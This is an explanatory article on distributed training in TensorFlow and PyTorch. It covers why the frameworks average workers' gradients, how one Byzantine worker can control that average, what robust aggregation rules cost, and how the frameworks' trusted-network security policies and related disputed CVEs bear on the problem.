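# Why TensorFlow and PyTorch average gradients without protection against corrupted updates, and what robust aggregation costs

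## How is one model trained on many machines, and what is a corrupted update?

Distributed training fits one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer takes part of the data and calculates an update, which is a set of changes to the model's internal numbers. The training software merges these updates into one and applies it to the model. TensorFlow, from Google, and PyTorch, which began at Facebook, are the two best-known frameworks for distributed training, and both merge updates by averaging them. An average counts every update equally, including a corrupted one from a broken or dishonest machine, so a single corrupted update spoils the result if it is large enough. Since 2017 researchers have proposed many alternatives, called robust aggregation rules, which limit how far a corrupted update can move the result, but neither framework uses one by default.

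### One step of training

A model is a function with d adjustable numbers, called parameters, and x is the full list of them. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 16,000 GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning), according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). A loss function Q(x) measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data. Training is the search for an x that makes Q small.

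The gradient of Q at x, written ∇Q(x), is a list of d numbers, one per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. A short step in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats this step.

An exact gradient takes a pass over the entire dataset for every step, which is far too slow at scale. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, makes do with an estimate. It draws a small random sample of b examples, the mini-batch, and averages their gradients:

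gₜ = (1/b) · [∇ℓ(xₜ; ξ₁) + … + ∇ℓ(xₜ; ξ_b)]

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · gₜ

Here ℓ(x; ξ) is the loss on a single example ξ, t counts the steps, and γₜ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Large language models are mostly trained with refinements of SGD such as AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, but these methods still compute their steps from gradients.

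Because each mini-batch is sampled at random, its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, and the sampling errors average out over many draws. These errors shrink slowly as the batch grows. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) points out that averaging over a mini-batch divides the standard deviation by the square root of the batch size. A batch a hundred times larger therefore reduces the standard deviation only tenfold. This variation makes corrupted updates harder to detect. Two healthy machines with different samples will almost never produce the same gradient, so a difference between their gradients is not enough to show that either one is corrupted.

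### Many workers, one model

In data-parallel training, n workers each hold a copy of the model and compute a gradient on their share of the mini-batch. TensorFlow's guide to distributed training gives the example of a batch of ten divided between two GPUs, with each receiving five. When the shares are equal, the average of the workers' gradients equals the gradient one machine would compute on the whole batch, apart from rounding.

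*Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts data parallelism with model parallelism, in which each machine holds only a piece of the model. The biggest runs use both, with a group of chips jointly holding one copy of the model and acting as a single worker.

The workers' gradients have to meet somewhere. In one arrangement a central machine, the server, holds the model. It sends the current parameters to all n workers; each computes a gradient on its own sample and returns it; the server feeds the n vectors v₁, …, vₙ into a function F and takes the step

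xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(v₁, …, vₙ).

The aggregation rule F takes n lists of d numbers and returns one list of d numbers. Ordinary training uses the mean, F = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a different rule.

The other arrangement has no server, only a group of equal machines. PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* design note describes the usual version. At the start, one process sends its parameters to all the others. In every step, each worker computes its gradient, and the machines average these gradients with an all-reduce, an operation that combines one vector from each machine and gives every machine the result. Each worker then applies the mean to its own copy of the model. The copies stay identical because they start identical and always receive the same update. An important difference from the server arrangement is that the server receives every worker's gradient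 separately, whereas after an all-reduce each machine has only the combined vector.

*Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) describes a looser, peer-to-peer version in which machines send their gradients to one another and each does its own aggregation.

Speed is the usual reason for training on many machines, but not the only one. In federated learning, phones or hospitals keep their data and send a server only what they have computed from it. The server's owner does not control those machines. Their data is also heterogeneous, meaning that its distribution varies from worker to worker, so gradients from honest workers differ more than they would in a data centre that shuffles one dataset among its own chips.

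### Where corrupted updates come from

An update is what a worker sends in a round, usually a gradient. A corrupted update differs from what an honest, working machine would have sent.

Ordinary software bugs produce corrupted updates. Between September and October 2026, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, checked three training frameworks with five models at Amazon and found 61 problems. In 32 cases the run continued without an error. Many of the 61 involved data preparation or saved files, but one corrupted a gradient directly. Some weights in the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their proper gradient because the software ran a second all-reduce across eight chips on a gradient it had already combined. Among 14 silent bugs in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for large language models, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, found cases of the opposite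 mistake, in which a missing all-reduce left a machine with only part of a sum. Such errors are hard to notice during training. In one of their examples, the training loss took 4,000 steps, more than six hours, to drift 3% away from that of a correct run.

Hardware can also return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Error-correcting codes protect data in memory but don't catch mistakes in arithmetic. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) cite Google's experience of a disruption every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models, and Meta's count of six incidents in a 54-day run. To test the effects, they flipped bits inside the matrix multiplications of small language models on a single GPU. Most flips did little, and only those in the exponent, the part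 of a number that sets its magnitude, had a measurable effect on the loss. But a flip in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, could increase the gradient's overall size from about 2 to anywhere between 100 and 10¹⁹, and in a few runs to infinity.

That was a stress test, with faults far more frequent than in practice. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* used real defective machines, on which the error within one step was small compared with the true gradient. A bad chip can evidently produce anything from a small error to a number that halts the run, and small errors may well be more common.

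A worker can also send a corrupted update if its training data contains false labels or doctored examples, even when its chip and code work correctly. It computes the correct gradient for that data, but the data misrepresents the task the model is meant to learn. Testing the chip or the code would not reveal the fault.

Lost packets affect the gradient only on some networks. TCP, the standard protocol for reliable delivery, resends packets until every one has arrived, which protects the gradient but can leave all the workers waiting for one straggler (*DBLP*, 2026). UDP, a simpler protocol, avoids the wait but guarantees neither delivery nor order. Papers disagree somewhat on how much harm this does. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019), in *AGGREGATHOR*, warn that under plain averaging, lost or shuffled packets from even one gradient can make training diverge. *Distributed Training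 using an Intelligent Network* (2026), which describes a design for combining gradients inside the network, treats the occasional loss of a packet on its way to the combining point as tolerable, because the packet holds only one site's contribution to a handful of weights. Losing a packet after that point does more damage because it holds every site's contribution.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what replaces the lost values. If the receiver can identify which values are missing, it can leave them out of the average, but if packets arrive out of order and nothing marks their position, values are applied to the wrong parameters. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) found that large-scale training stays stable over an unreliable network with suitable precautions on the receiving side.

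Lastly, someone who controls a participating machine can deliberately send corrupted updates to stall the training or steer it towards a different model. Doing this inside a company's own data centre requires a break-in, but in federated learning an attacker may only need to join the training.

### The Byzantine model

The standard way to treat such varied faults in distributed computing is to assume that a faulty component may behave in any way at all. Such a component is called Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals besieging a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". In milder models, a faulty machine can only crash, skip a reply or answer at the wrong time.

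In training, a Byzantine worker is one that may send any list of d numbers. A guarantee that holds against every possible list therefore covers updates corrupted by a bug, a faulty chip, bad data or a saboteur, and nobody has to diagnose the cause. The number of corrupted updates that a rule can tolerate is called f. The operator sets f in advance because no one can count the corrupted updates directly.

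Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, know what the honest workers have sent, and collaborate. Damaskinos and colleagues also give them unlimited computing power and arbitrarily fast communication. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) allows the set of faulty machines to change from one step to the next. Averaging gives no protection against such workers, since Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single one can make the average equal any vector. A failing chip is a much weaker threat, because it neither reads the other gradients nor coordinates with other failing chips. Defences designed for Byzantine workers therefore provide more protection than hardware faults alone require.

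Most of this work limits the opponent by assuming that the server is trustworthy and that each message arrives under its sender's real name, so one worker cannot pose as ten. The most important assumption is that fewer than half of the workers are corrupted. Lamport and colleagues needed more than two thirds of their generals to be loyal, because a traitor could tell different generals different things. A trusted server prevents this by receiving a single message from each worker, but the problem returns when equal machines work without a server.

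The failure model allows corrupted updates to have any content, but only if they come from a minority of workers, so it does not cover every cause. The eightfold gradient at Amazon, for example, came from code that every copy of the trained model would run. All n updates would then be wrong in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, use a definition that makes "robust" exact. Take any n vectors, pick any n − f of them as the honest ones, and let v̄ be their average. A rule F is robust if, whichever ones were picked,

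‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄‖² ≤ κ · (the average of ‖vᵢ − v̄‖² over the honest workers)

for some fixed number κ. The output must stay close to the honest average, and "close" depends on how widely the honest updates scatter. If they all coincide, F must return exactly their common value. If they differ a lot, because of small mini-batches or heterogeneous data, F has room to be wrong. No rule can make κ smaller than f/(n − 2f). With ten workers that floor is 1/8 for f = 1 and 2 for f = 4, and at f = 5 the formula breaks down, which is the one-half limit again.

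Robust aggregation is a way of combining updates during training. In machine learning, "robust" also commonly describes a finished model that withstands adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Robust aggregation does not address adversarial examples.

### Three kinds of cost

With n workers and d parameters, computing the mean takes about n · d additions. Many robust rules take more computation because they sort the workers' values for each parameter or measure the distance between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of gradients.

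Robust aggregation also adds communication, because the rule generally needs each worker's gradient individually, and gradients are large. At two bytes per number, one full gradient for Llama 3 405B takes up 810 gigabytes. When Guerraoui and colleagues added robust rules to TensorFlow and PyTorch through their Garfield library, communication accounted for more than 75% of the extra time compared with the plain framework, and computing the rules accounted for 11%.

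A robust aggregation rule that discards or distorts honest gradients may also need more steps to reach the same accuracy, or may never reach it. If each step takes 10% longer and the run needs twice as many steps, training takes 2.2 times as long, but timing single steps would show only the 10% increase. Guerraoui and colleagues saw accuracy fall by up to 10% in their robust deployments. Ruan and colleagues proved that heterogeneous data can leave an error that no amount of further training removes.

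## Why is averaging the default if one bad update can ruin it?

Averaging lets many machines train the model that one machine would have trained on all the data. When every worker is honest, averaging is also the most accurate way to combine their gradients, under conditions that often hold at least roughly. Both advantages depend on giving every update a fixed weight, which also lets a single Byzantine worker control the result.

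### One large batch, split among workers

Suppose that each of n workers draws b examples, and that worker j sends vⱼ, the mean gradient over its own examples ξⱼ₁, …, ξⱼ_b. The mean of the workers' gradients is then

(v₁ + … + vₙ)/n = (1/n) · Σⱼ [(1/b) · Σᵢ ∇ℓ(x; ξⱼᵢ)] = (1/nb) · Σⱼ Σᵢ ∇ℓ(x; ξⱼᵢ).

If n workers each compute the average gradient of b examples, the mean of their results equals the gradient of a single mini-batch of all nb examples. For example, if one worker's two examples have gradients 1 and 3 and another's have 2 and 6, the workers send 2 and 4. These average to 3, which is also the mean of all four gradients. The median doesn't guarantee this match. If three workers with equal numbers of examples send 0, 0 and 3, the median is 0, but one machine with all the data would compute 1.

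The average of the workers' gradients equals the mean over the whole batch only if each worker has the same number of examples. If one worker has three examples with gradient 1 and another has one example with gradient 5, they send 1 and 5, which average to 3, but the mean over the four examples is 2. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal et al. (2017) recommend that each worker divide its summed loss by the size of the whole batch instead of the size of its own share. The all-reduce then only has to add the gradients, as it normally does, and the result is correct for unequal shares too.

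In *PyTorch Distributed*, Li, Zhao and colleagues at Facebook (2020) required distributed training to be equivalent to local training, because users expect the same model they would get from training locally. They also considered it unacceptable to make developers rewrite their programs. In their example, one line turns a single-machine script into a distributed one.

PyTorch's developers rejected averaging the workers' models after each step, partly because it breaks the equivalence between distributed and local training. Many optimisers keep a running record of past gradients. If each worker records only its own gradients, the records drift apart and the workers start to update their models in conflicting directions. A robust rule applied to gradients would avoid that drift, since every copy of the model would still receive the same update. But its output would generally not be the gradient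 of the whole batch, so a developer could no longer expect a distributed run to match a local one.

Because of this equivalence, users need to retune little when they distribute training. The documentation for PyTorch's *DistributedDataParallel* advises that in most cases they can treat the distributed model and the ordinary one as the same, with the same learning rate for the same total batch. Goyal and colleagues moved two kinds of image model from one GPU to eight without searching for new settings. But if a user sums the loss over examples instead of averaging it, the gradient on M machines is M times smaller than on one machine with the whole batch.

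Their paper also describes an exception, batch normalisation, a common component of image models that rescales values inside the network using statistics from the current mini-batch. The loss on one example therefore depends on the other examples in its batch, so eight workers with 32 images each get a slightly different result from one machine with 256. Goyal and colleagues dealt with this by keeping each worker's share at 32 images no matter how many workers they added.

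### What the extra workers buy

Each honest worker's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, so the mean of n such gradients is unbiased too. If the workers draw their examples independently, and each gradient has variance σ² in some parameter, the variance of the mean is

(1/n²) · (σ² + … + σ²) = σ²/n.

Averaging gradients from sixteen workers therefore reduces the standard deviation to a quarter of a single worker's, just as a mini-batch sixteen times larger would. This works only if the workers draw their examples independently. If all sixteen drew the same examples, they would send the same gradient, and averaging would not reduce the standard deviation.

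A less noisy gradient allows a longer step. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived how far one step can be expected to lower the loss if its length is the best possible for a total batch of B examples:

ΔL(B) = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

ΔL_max is the reduction that an exact gradient would give. B_noise, the noise scale, measures roughly how much gradients vary between examples, relative to the size of the true gradient. When the batch is a tenth of the noise scale, a step achieves 9% of the maximum, and doubling the number of workers nearly doubles this to 17%. When the batch is ten times the noise scale, doubling the workers only raises the figure from 91% to 95%.

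Goyal and colleagues cut the training time of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 29 hours on 8 GPUs to one hour on 256 GPUs, with no loss of accuracy. They increased the batch size from 256 images to 8,192 and raised the learning rate by the same factor of 32, gradually over the first five passes through the data. Accuracy fell rapidly when batches exceeded about 8,000 images.

The useful batch size for a language model changes during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, at different batch sizes. The largest batch that did no harm was close to zero at the start, grew quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or some 17 million tokens (word fragments). They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch that grew with this limit, and reached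 a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

The same measurements cast doubt on using the noise scale to predict the limit, since the simplified version that engineers compute in practice was too low by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses the noise scale only as an intuition for why the gains level off. The formula is probably best read the same way, as a guide to the shape of the curve. Once the gains level off, extra honest gradients add little, so the argument for using every one of them weakens.

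### In what sense the mean is optimal

Averaging with equal weights is only one way to combine n gradients linearly. A general weighted sum λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ is unbiased as long as the weights add up to 1, and its variance is σ² · (λ₁² + … + λₙ²). Write each weight as 1/n plus a deviation δᵢ. The deviations must add up to zero, so the sum of the squared weights is

1/n + (δ₁² + … + δₙ²).

When workers' gradients are uncorrelated, unbiased estimates of the same gradient with equal variance σ², a weighted average has the smallest variance if all the weights are equal. With four workers, equal weights give a variance of 0.25σ², while weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.28σ². Statisticians call the mean the best linear unbiased estimator under these conditions, a special case of the Gauss–Markov theorem.

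The theorem assumes that the workers' gradients are uncorrelated and equally noisy, which is reasonable for machines that draw equal random shares from one dataset but not for hospitals with different patients. It also compares the mean only with other linear, unbiased rules. If the gradients follow a normal distribution, the mean beats non-linear unbiased rules as well, and the median of a large number of workers has about 1.57 times the mean's variance. An operator who replaced the mean with the median would then need about 57% more workers for equally precise gradients.

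When data are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are fairly common, the mean can lose this advantage even if no machine is faulty. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys estimators for such data, including the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values, and the median of means, which averages within groups and takes the median of those averages. Both resemble rules that others have proposed against Byzantine workers. The resemblance is unsurprising because an honest outlier and a corrupted update can look alike to the server.

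The mean is also the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the workers' vectors, as Blanchard and colleagues note. Squaring makes one distant vector count for far more than several nearby ones, so the mean moves a long way toward it.

### How one worker controls the average

The proof by Blanchard and colleagues that one Byzantine worker can dictate the average covers every linear rule, that is, any rule of the form

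F(v₁, …, vₙ) = λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ

in which no weight is zero. Suppose that worker n is Byzantine and wants the output to be some vector U. It sets F equal to U and solves for its own contribution:

vₙ = (U − λ₁v₁ − … − λₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Since λₙ is not zero, this vector always exists. When the server adds it to the others, the honest contributions cancel and U remains. For the ordinary mean, where every weight is 1/n, the formula becomes

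vₙ = nU − (v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁).

If three honest workers compute gradients of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for one parameter, a fourth worker can make the average −10 by sending 4 × (−10) − 3.0 = −43. The server then computes (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.2 − 43)/4 = −10. The honest gradients alone would have decreased the parameter slightly, but this average increases it by ten times as much. The median of the same four numbers is 0.9, halfway between 0.8 and 1.0.

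| The fourth worker sends | Mean of the four | Median of the four |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (an honest value) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| −1.0 (the honest value reversed) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| −43 | −10 | 0.9 |
| −100 | −24.25 | 0.9 |

However large a number the fourth worker sends, it cannot push the median below 0.9 or above 1.1. The mean has no such limits.

Changing the weights does not fix a linear rule. If the server gave the fourth worker a weight of 0.01 and the others 0.33 each, the attacker could still get −10 by sending −1,099. A weight of zero would work, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the server would have to know which worker to exclude. Adding honest workers doesn't help much either. With 999 of them and an average honest gradient of 1, the attacker has to send −10,999, which is no harder than sending −43.

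With many parameters, the attacker solves the equation separately for each one. Under plain SGD, it can also choose the next model. To replace the current parameters xₜ with another list x*, it makes the average equal U = (xₜ − x*)/γₜ, and the update takes the model to x* in one step. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale the step, so the attacker no longer controls the model directly, but it still controls the average. Damaskinos and colleagues estimate that the attacker's calculation takes about n · d operations per round, as many as the server needs for averaging.

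An attacker needs to know the honest gradients to move the average to an exact target, but can do damage without knowing them. For example, an attacker who knew nothing about the other three workers could send −40 and move the average to −9.25. The proof depends only on the formula for combining gradients, so it applies to both an all-reduce and a central server.

Accidental faults are less worrying, because an error of size e in one worker's gradient, such as a slightly defective chip might produce, shifts the mean of n workers' gradients by only e/n. A worker that sends zeros shortens the step to (n − 1)/n of its length. Averaging fails when the corrupted values are enormous. One gradient of size 10¹⁹, the largest finite value in the bit-flip experiments of Altenbernd and colleagues, would still give a mean above 10¹⁴ when averaged over 16,000 workers. Averaging over more workers does not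 reduce infinity or NaN ("not a number"), the code that computers use for undefined results.

Engineers have long protected other distributed systems by having several machines do the same work and compare answers. This suits training poorly because workers reduce the variance of the gradient only if they process different examples. If three workers compute every gradient, the operator pays for three machines but gets the precision of one. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such replication defeats the purpose of distributing the work. If the workers instead use different data and agree on an update, they cannot check that anyone computed it correctly. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) still uses some replication. It gives each portion of a batch to several workers, takes the majority answer for each portion, and then takes a median of the results.

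### Tests on plain TensorFlow and PyTorch

The proof establishes that a corrupted update can ruin the average. Two groups of researchers tried it on working systems.

Damaskinos and colleagues built AggregaThor, a version of TensorFlow with robust aggregation, and tested it on a cluster of nineteen workers and one server. They trained a neural network with 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. They compared three runs with a mini-batch size of 250: ordinary TensorFlow with no faults, ordinary TensorFlow with one worker sending corrupted data, and AggregaThor with one such worker and f set to 1.

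With the faulty worker, ordinary TensorFlow diverged, meaning that its parameters moved away from any useful solution. AggregaThor's accuracy stayed close to that of the fault-free run. The researchers call this a "mild" form of Byzantine behaviour because the corrupted values were not designed to do harm. But each of the nineteen workers has a weight of only about 5%, so those values were presumably very large, or not finite numbers at all.

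They also tested lost packets, using a modified network layer that did not resend them. When they artificially dropped 10% of packets, ordinary averaging diverged again. They acknowledge that this setting is harsh for a data centre but consider it realistic for machines communicating over long distances.

Guerraoui and colleagues ran a similar test on PyTorch while checking their Garfield library. They trained a small image model, CifarNet, with eleven workers, one of them Byzantine. The Byzantine worker either replaced its gradient with random values or reversed it and multiplied it by 100. Plain PyTorch failed to learn under either attack, while the robust system reached normal accuracy.

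The reversed attack depends heavily on amplification. If all eleven workers compute roughly the same gradient g but one sends −100g, the average is (10g − 100g)/11, or about −8.2g, so each step goes in the wrong direction and is about eight times too long. Without the multiplication by 100, the average would be 9g/11, a step in the right direction at about 82% of its proper length, and training would probably have continued with little trouble. PyTorch's failure in this test is therefore evidence about large corrupted updates, but only weak evidence about wrong updates of ordinary size.

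Guerraoui and colleagues also attacked a crash-tolerant system, which keeps spare copies of the server in case one stops responding but still averages the gradients, and it failed too. Spare servers cannot help when a working server includes a corrupted gradient in the average. The comparison is imperfect, however, because in both this system and the robust one, they corrupted one of the three servers as well as one of the workers.

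Both papers used small image models, and Guerraoui and colleagues call their test, which ran for only 20 passes through the data, a "sanity check". These limits hardly weaken the main finding, which is proved for models of any size. They matter more for the evidence that the robust systems work, since a rule that withstands random or reversed gradients may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

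The tests do not measure how often such faults occur, because the researchers made one worker faulty in each test and observed the consequences. Fault rates in real clusters have to come from operators' records. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of their paper, that the frameworks had "largely ignored the possibility of failures". Whether this was an oversight or a sensible tradeoff depends on how often large corrupted updates occur and whether something other than the aggregation rule catches them.

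## What do TensorFlow and PyTorch assume about the machines they run on?

Both frameworks assume that every machine in a training job is honest and keeps running. Their developers tell operators to keep untrusted machines off the network, because the software runs whatever another machine on that network sends it. This weakens the protection from robust aggregation, which assumes that a Byzantine worker can only send bad gradients. On an unmodified framework, that worker may be able to do much more, such as rewrite the model directly.

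### A private network

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, which shipped with version 2.6, describes the distributed features as "intended for internal communication only". TensorFlow's policy uses the same phrase for the TensorFlow server, the program through which a machine takes part in a distributed job. Both projects cite "performance reasons" for leaving out authorization and encryption. Both policies warn that the software accepts connections from anywhere and executes what it receives without checks. Anyone who can reach the network can therefore run any program with the privileges of the person who started the training.

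Authorization controls who may give a machine instructions, and encryption stops others from reading its messages. Neither would show whether a gradient is correct. A machine with a defective chip could be fully authorized and still send a wrong gradient over an encrypted connection. The "performance reasons" in the two policies therefore explain why the frameworks lack authorization and encryption, but not why they average gradients.

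Robust aggregation rules assume that one worker cannot pose as several. So an operator who wanted to use such a rule against attackers would first have to add the identity checks that TensorFlow and PyTorch leave out.

Both policies are about attackers, and neither mentions a machine that belongs on the network but computes a wrong gradient by accident. PyTorch's policy comes closest with a warning about models whose developers used data from unknown sources, which links to two papers on data poisoning.

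Other machine-learning projects have made the same choice. XGBoost is a library for models built from decision trees. Its *Security disclosure* says the developers decided against authentication and encryption between workers, again for performance reasons, and advises users to train on a secured network. vLLM, a system for running finished language models, uses some of PyTorch's distributed features, and its documentation repeats PyTorch's warnings.

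An old security guide for MXNet, a deep-learning framework from the Apache Software Foundation, describes a design that relies even more on trust. MXNet assumed that the machines were "fully trusted" and did not authenticate them. A worker could also send the server a custom optimiser, the code that combines the gradients, and the server would run it without further checks. A Byzantine worker could presumably have used this to replace a robust rule with its own.

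### Running another machine's code

CVE-2024-48063, an October 2024 entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, concerns PyTorch's RemoteModule, which lets a program on one machine create and use part of a model on another. The machines exchange Python objects as bytes, and the receiver rebuilds each object from its bytes, a process called deserialization. Rebuilding a Python object this way can run code that the sender chose, so someone able to send a malicious object could take control of the receiving machine.

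OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the problem 9.8 out of 10, or "critical". But MITRE's *CVE-2024-48063* (2024), the official record, is tagged "disputed", with a note that several parties consider this "intended behavior in PyTorch distributed computing". The *CVE-2024-48063* entry from Debian, a Linux distribution, calls the report a non-issue because PyTorch's developers document the feature for internal communication only.

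The high score and the dismissal are compatible because the score reflects how much damage an attacker could do over a network without a password, while Debian assumes that the operator has kept attackers off that network. OSV lists version 2.5.0 as the fix, but Debian still marks its 2.6.0 package as vulnerable. OSV's entry is probably based on the original report, which named versions up to 2.4.1. The policy that came with 2.6 has the same warning about running code without checks.

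Two similar reports were closed or withdrawn. In CVE-2024-5480, a worker could send a function to the machine coordinating the training, which would run it. The function could be Python's *eval*, which executes any text as code. Bonaccorso (2024) filed this for Debian as a "grave" bug in June, in *Bug#1072969*, and closed it as a non-issue in October. GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) marks the other report as withdrawn because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch".

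Security scanners had picked up the warnings by then. In a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a user asked why a scanner still flagged PyTorch after an upgrade. People replied that the distributed features are meant only for a trusted environment. The user passed this on to the team running the scanner, who removed the flag.

All three reports involve PyTorch's remote procedure call system, which lets one machine run functions on another. Ordinary gradient averaging does not need that system, because an all-reduce exchanges arrays of numbers, so a job that only averages gradients exposes less to an attacker. But PyTorch's developers do not promise that such a job is safe, and their policy lists c10d, the library behind all-reduce, among the parts without authorization. Some of PyTorch's group operations also exchange Python objects,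 and PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017), a manual page last updated in January 2026, warns that these should be used only with trusted data.

### Bypassing the aggregation rule in TensorFlow

Early versions of TensorFlow represented a computation as a graph of operations with data flowing between them. In distributed training, a single graph covered every machine, and any machine could add operations to it and run them on any other. Damaskinos and colleagues pointed out that a robust aggregation rule could not protect such a system by itself, because a Byzantine worker could keep overwriting the shared parameters.

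In TensorFlow's own example of distributed training at the time, each worker wrote its changes directly into the shared parameters, so this kind of overwriting would not have required an unusual program.

To build AggregaThor, a robust version of TensorFlow, Damaskinos and colleagues changed TensorFlow's code so that the parameter server discards graphs and execution requests from other machines. Only the server builds the graph, including the parts that the workers run. It sends the workers their instructions and gets gradients back.

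They present this patch as preventing a worker from running code on any other machine, but the change they describe applies only to the server. Workers must still accept graphs to have anything to compute. It is unclear what would stop a Byzantine worker from sending a graph to an honest worker and taking it over. If it could, one corrupted worker could take over enough others to form a majority, which no robust aggregation rule tolerates.

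Guerraoui and colleagues went further in Garfield, their library for both frameworks, by having each machine build its own copy of the graph, so none can edit another's. The server requests gradients, and each worker replies with a list of numbers. A Byzantine worker can no longer change the program on another machine, but it can still put any numbers in its reply, which is the threat that robust rules assume.

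The separate graphs take more memory and slow down communication. Garfield cannot use TensorFlow's fast built-in system for exchanging data, so it must convert each gradient into a general message format and back. Guerraoui and colleagues found that these conversions took noticeable time. PyTorch did not need them because its communication functions work directly on its own arrays. Some of Garfield's overhead on TensorFlow therefore comes from isolating the machines from one another, rather than from calculating a median or any other robust rule.

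TensorFlow 2 has since made it the default to run operations immediately instead of building a graph first. But the server described in TensorFlow's current policy still executes graphs from anyone who connects, so the weakness still matters to an operator who expects Byzantine workers.

### Workers that stop responding

A Byzantine worker can also do harm by sending nothing, because the other machines may wait for it and stall the whole job. Damaskinos and colleagues noted in 2019 that TensorFlow would wait indefinitely for a machine that did not respond. A year later, Guerraoui and colleagues reported that PyTorch's group operations blocked indefinitely if a process crashed or the network failed.

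PyTorch now has time limits, which default to 10 minutes with NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, and 30 minutes with other communication libraries. When the time runs out, PyTorch aborts the operation and the process crashes. The developers chose a crash because GPUs work in the background, so later calculations could otherwise use corrupted data from the failed operation. In a job with 16,000 GPUs, a 10-minute wait wastes about 2,700 GPU-hours, but users can set a shorter limit.

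Garfield avoids much of this waiting. Its server can request gradients from all n workers and continue with the fastest n − f replies, so up to f silent workers do not delay it, but it may leave out honest workers that are merely slow. An ordinary all-reduce must wait for a contribution from every member of the group.

PyTorch also has a newer function, *shrink_group*, which creates a smaller group without certain workers. It could remove a machine that keeps sending corrupted updates, but only if the caller knows which machine to exclude and the communication library supports shrinking. Another option is to dissolve the group and form a new one while the job is running, but the developers list this as "unsupported/untested" because it is hard to get all the processes to restart in sync.

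PyTorch's developers are also building TorchComms, a new communication layer beneath the existing functions. Red Hat, a software company, reported in July 2026 that TorchComms cut the time to set up communication among 96,000 GPUs from 265 seconds to 24. Large jobs repeat this setup each time they restart after a fault, so a faster setup reduces the time lost to each crash. These figures come from a new communication library called NCCLX, which still failed in Red Hat's test when called through PyTorch's standard interface.

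The TorchComms design also leaves room for future fault-tolerance operations. These would presumably handle machines that fail or disappear, since Red Hat's account doesn't mention detecting wrong gradients. A time limit doesn't catch wrong gradients either, because it only checks whether a worker has replied, and a worker can send a corrupted gradient on time.

### Replacing the average

PyTorch's all-reduce can add or multiply the workers' values, take their minimum or maximum, or combine them with bitwise operations. With NCCL it can also average them. It does not offer a median, a trimmed mean or any other robust rule. Users who want one have to write it themselves, which PyTorch officially supports through communication hooks.

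A hook is a function that replaces the usual all-reduce. PyTorch divides each gradient into buckets so it can send one part while computing the rest. It passes each bucket to the hook and uses the result as the combined gradient. According to PyTorch's *DDP Communication Hooks*, the built-in hooks perform a plain all-reduce, compress gradients to save bandwidth, or help with debugging. None of them is robust, but users can supply their own.

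A hook that takes a median would work like this:

1. Each worker collects the current bucket from every other worker, using an operation called all-gather.
2. For each parameter, it takes the median of the n values.
3. It returns the list of medians, which PyTorch uses in place of the average.

This takes only a few lines of code, but a simple version has several weaknesses. PyTorch's ordinary median function returns NaN if any input is NaN, so a worker could defeat the hook by sending one. The programmer would have to filter out NaNs or use the version of the function that ignores them. Damaskinos and colleagues made sure their own robust rules could handle infinite and undefined values, and they call this ability crucial against malicious workers.

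Some robust rules compare whole gradients and discard those far from the rest. These rules are harder to implement in a hook because a hook receives only one bucket at a time. If it compared each bucket separately, it could keep a worker's values in one bucket and discard them in the next, which is a different rule with different guarantees. The hook could instead hold all the buckets until the last one arrives, but PyTorch would then lose the time it saves by sending early buckets during the computation.

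The hook also runs on every worker, and no trusted server checks what the workers receive. A Byzantine worker that managed to send different values to different machines could make them calculate different medians, and their copies of the model would then diverge. PyTorch has a gather operation that collects every worker's values on one process, which could act as a trusted server, but the programmer would have to build the rest.

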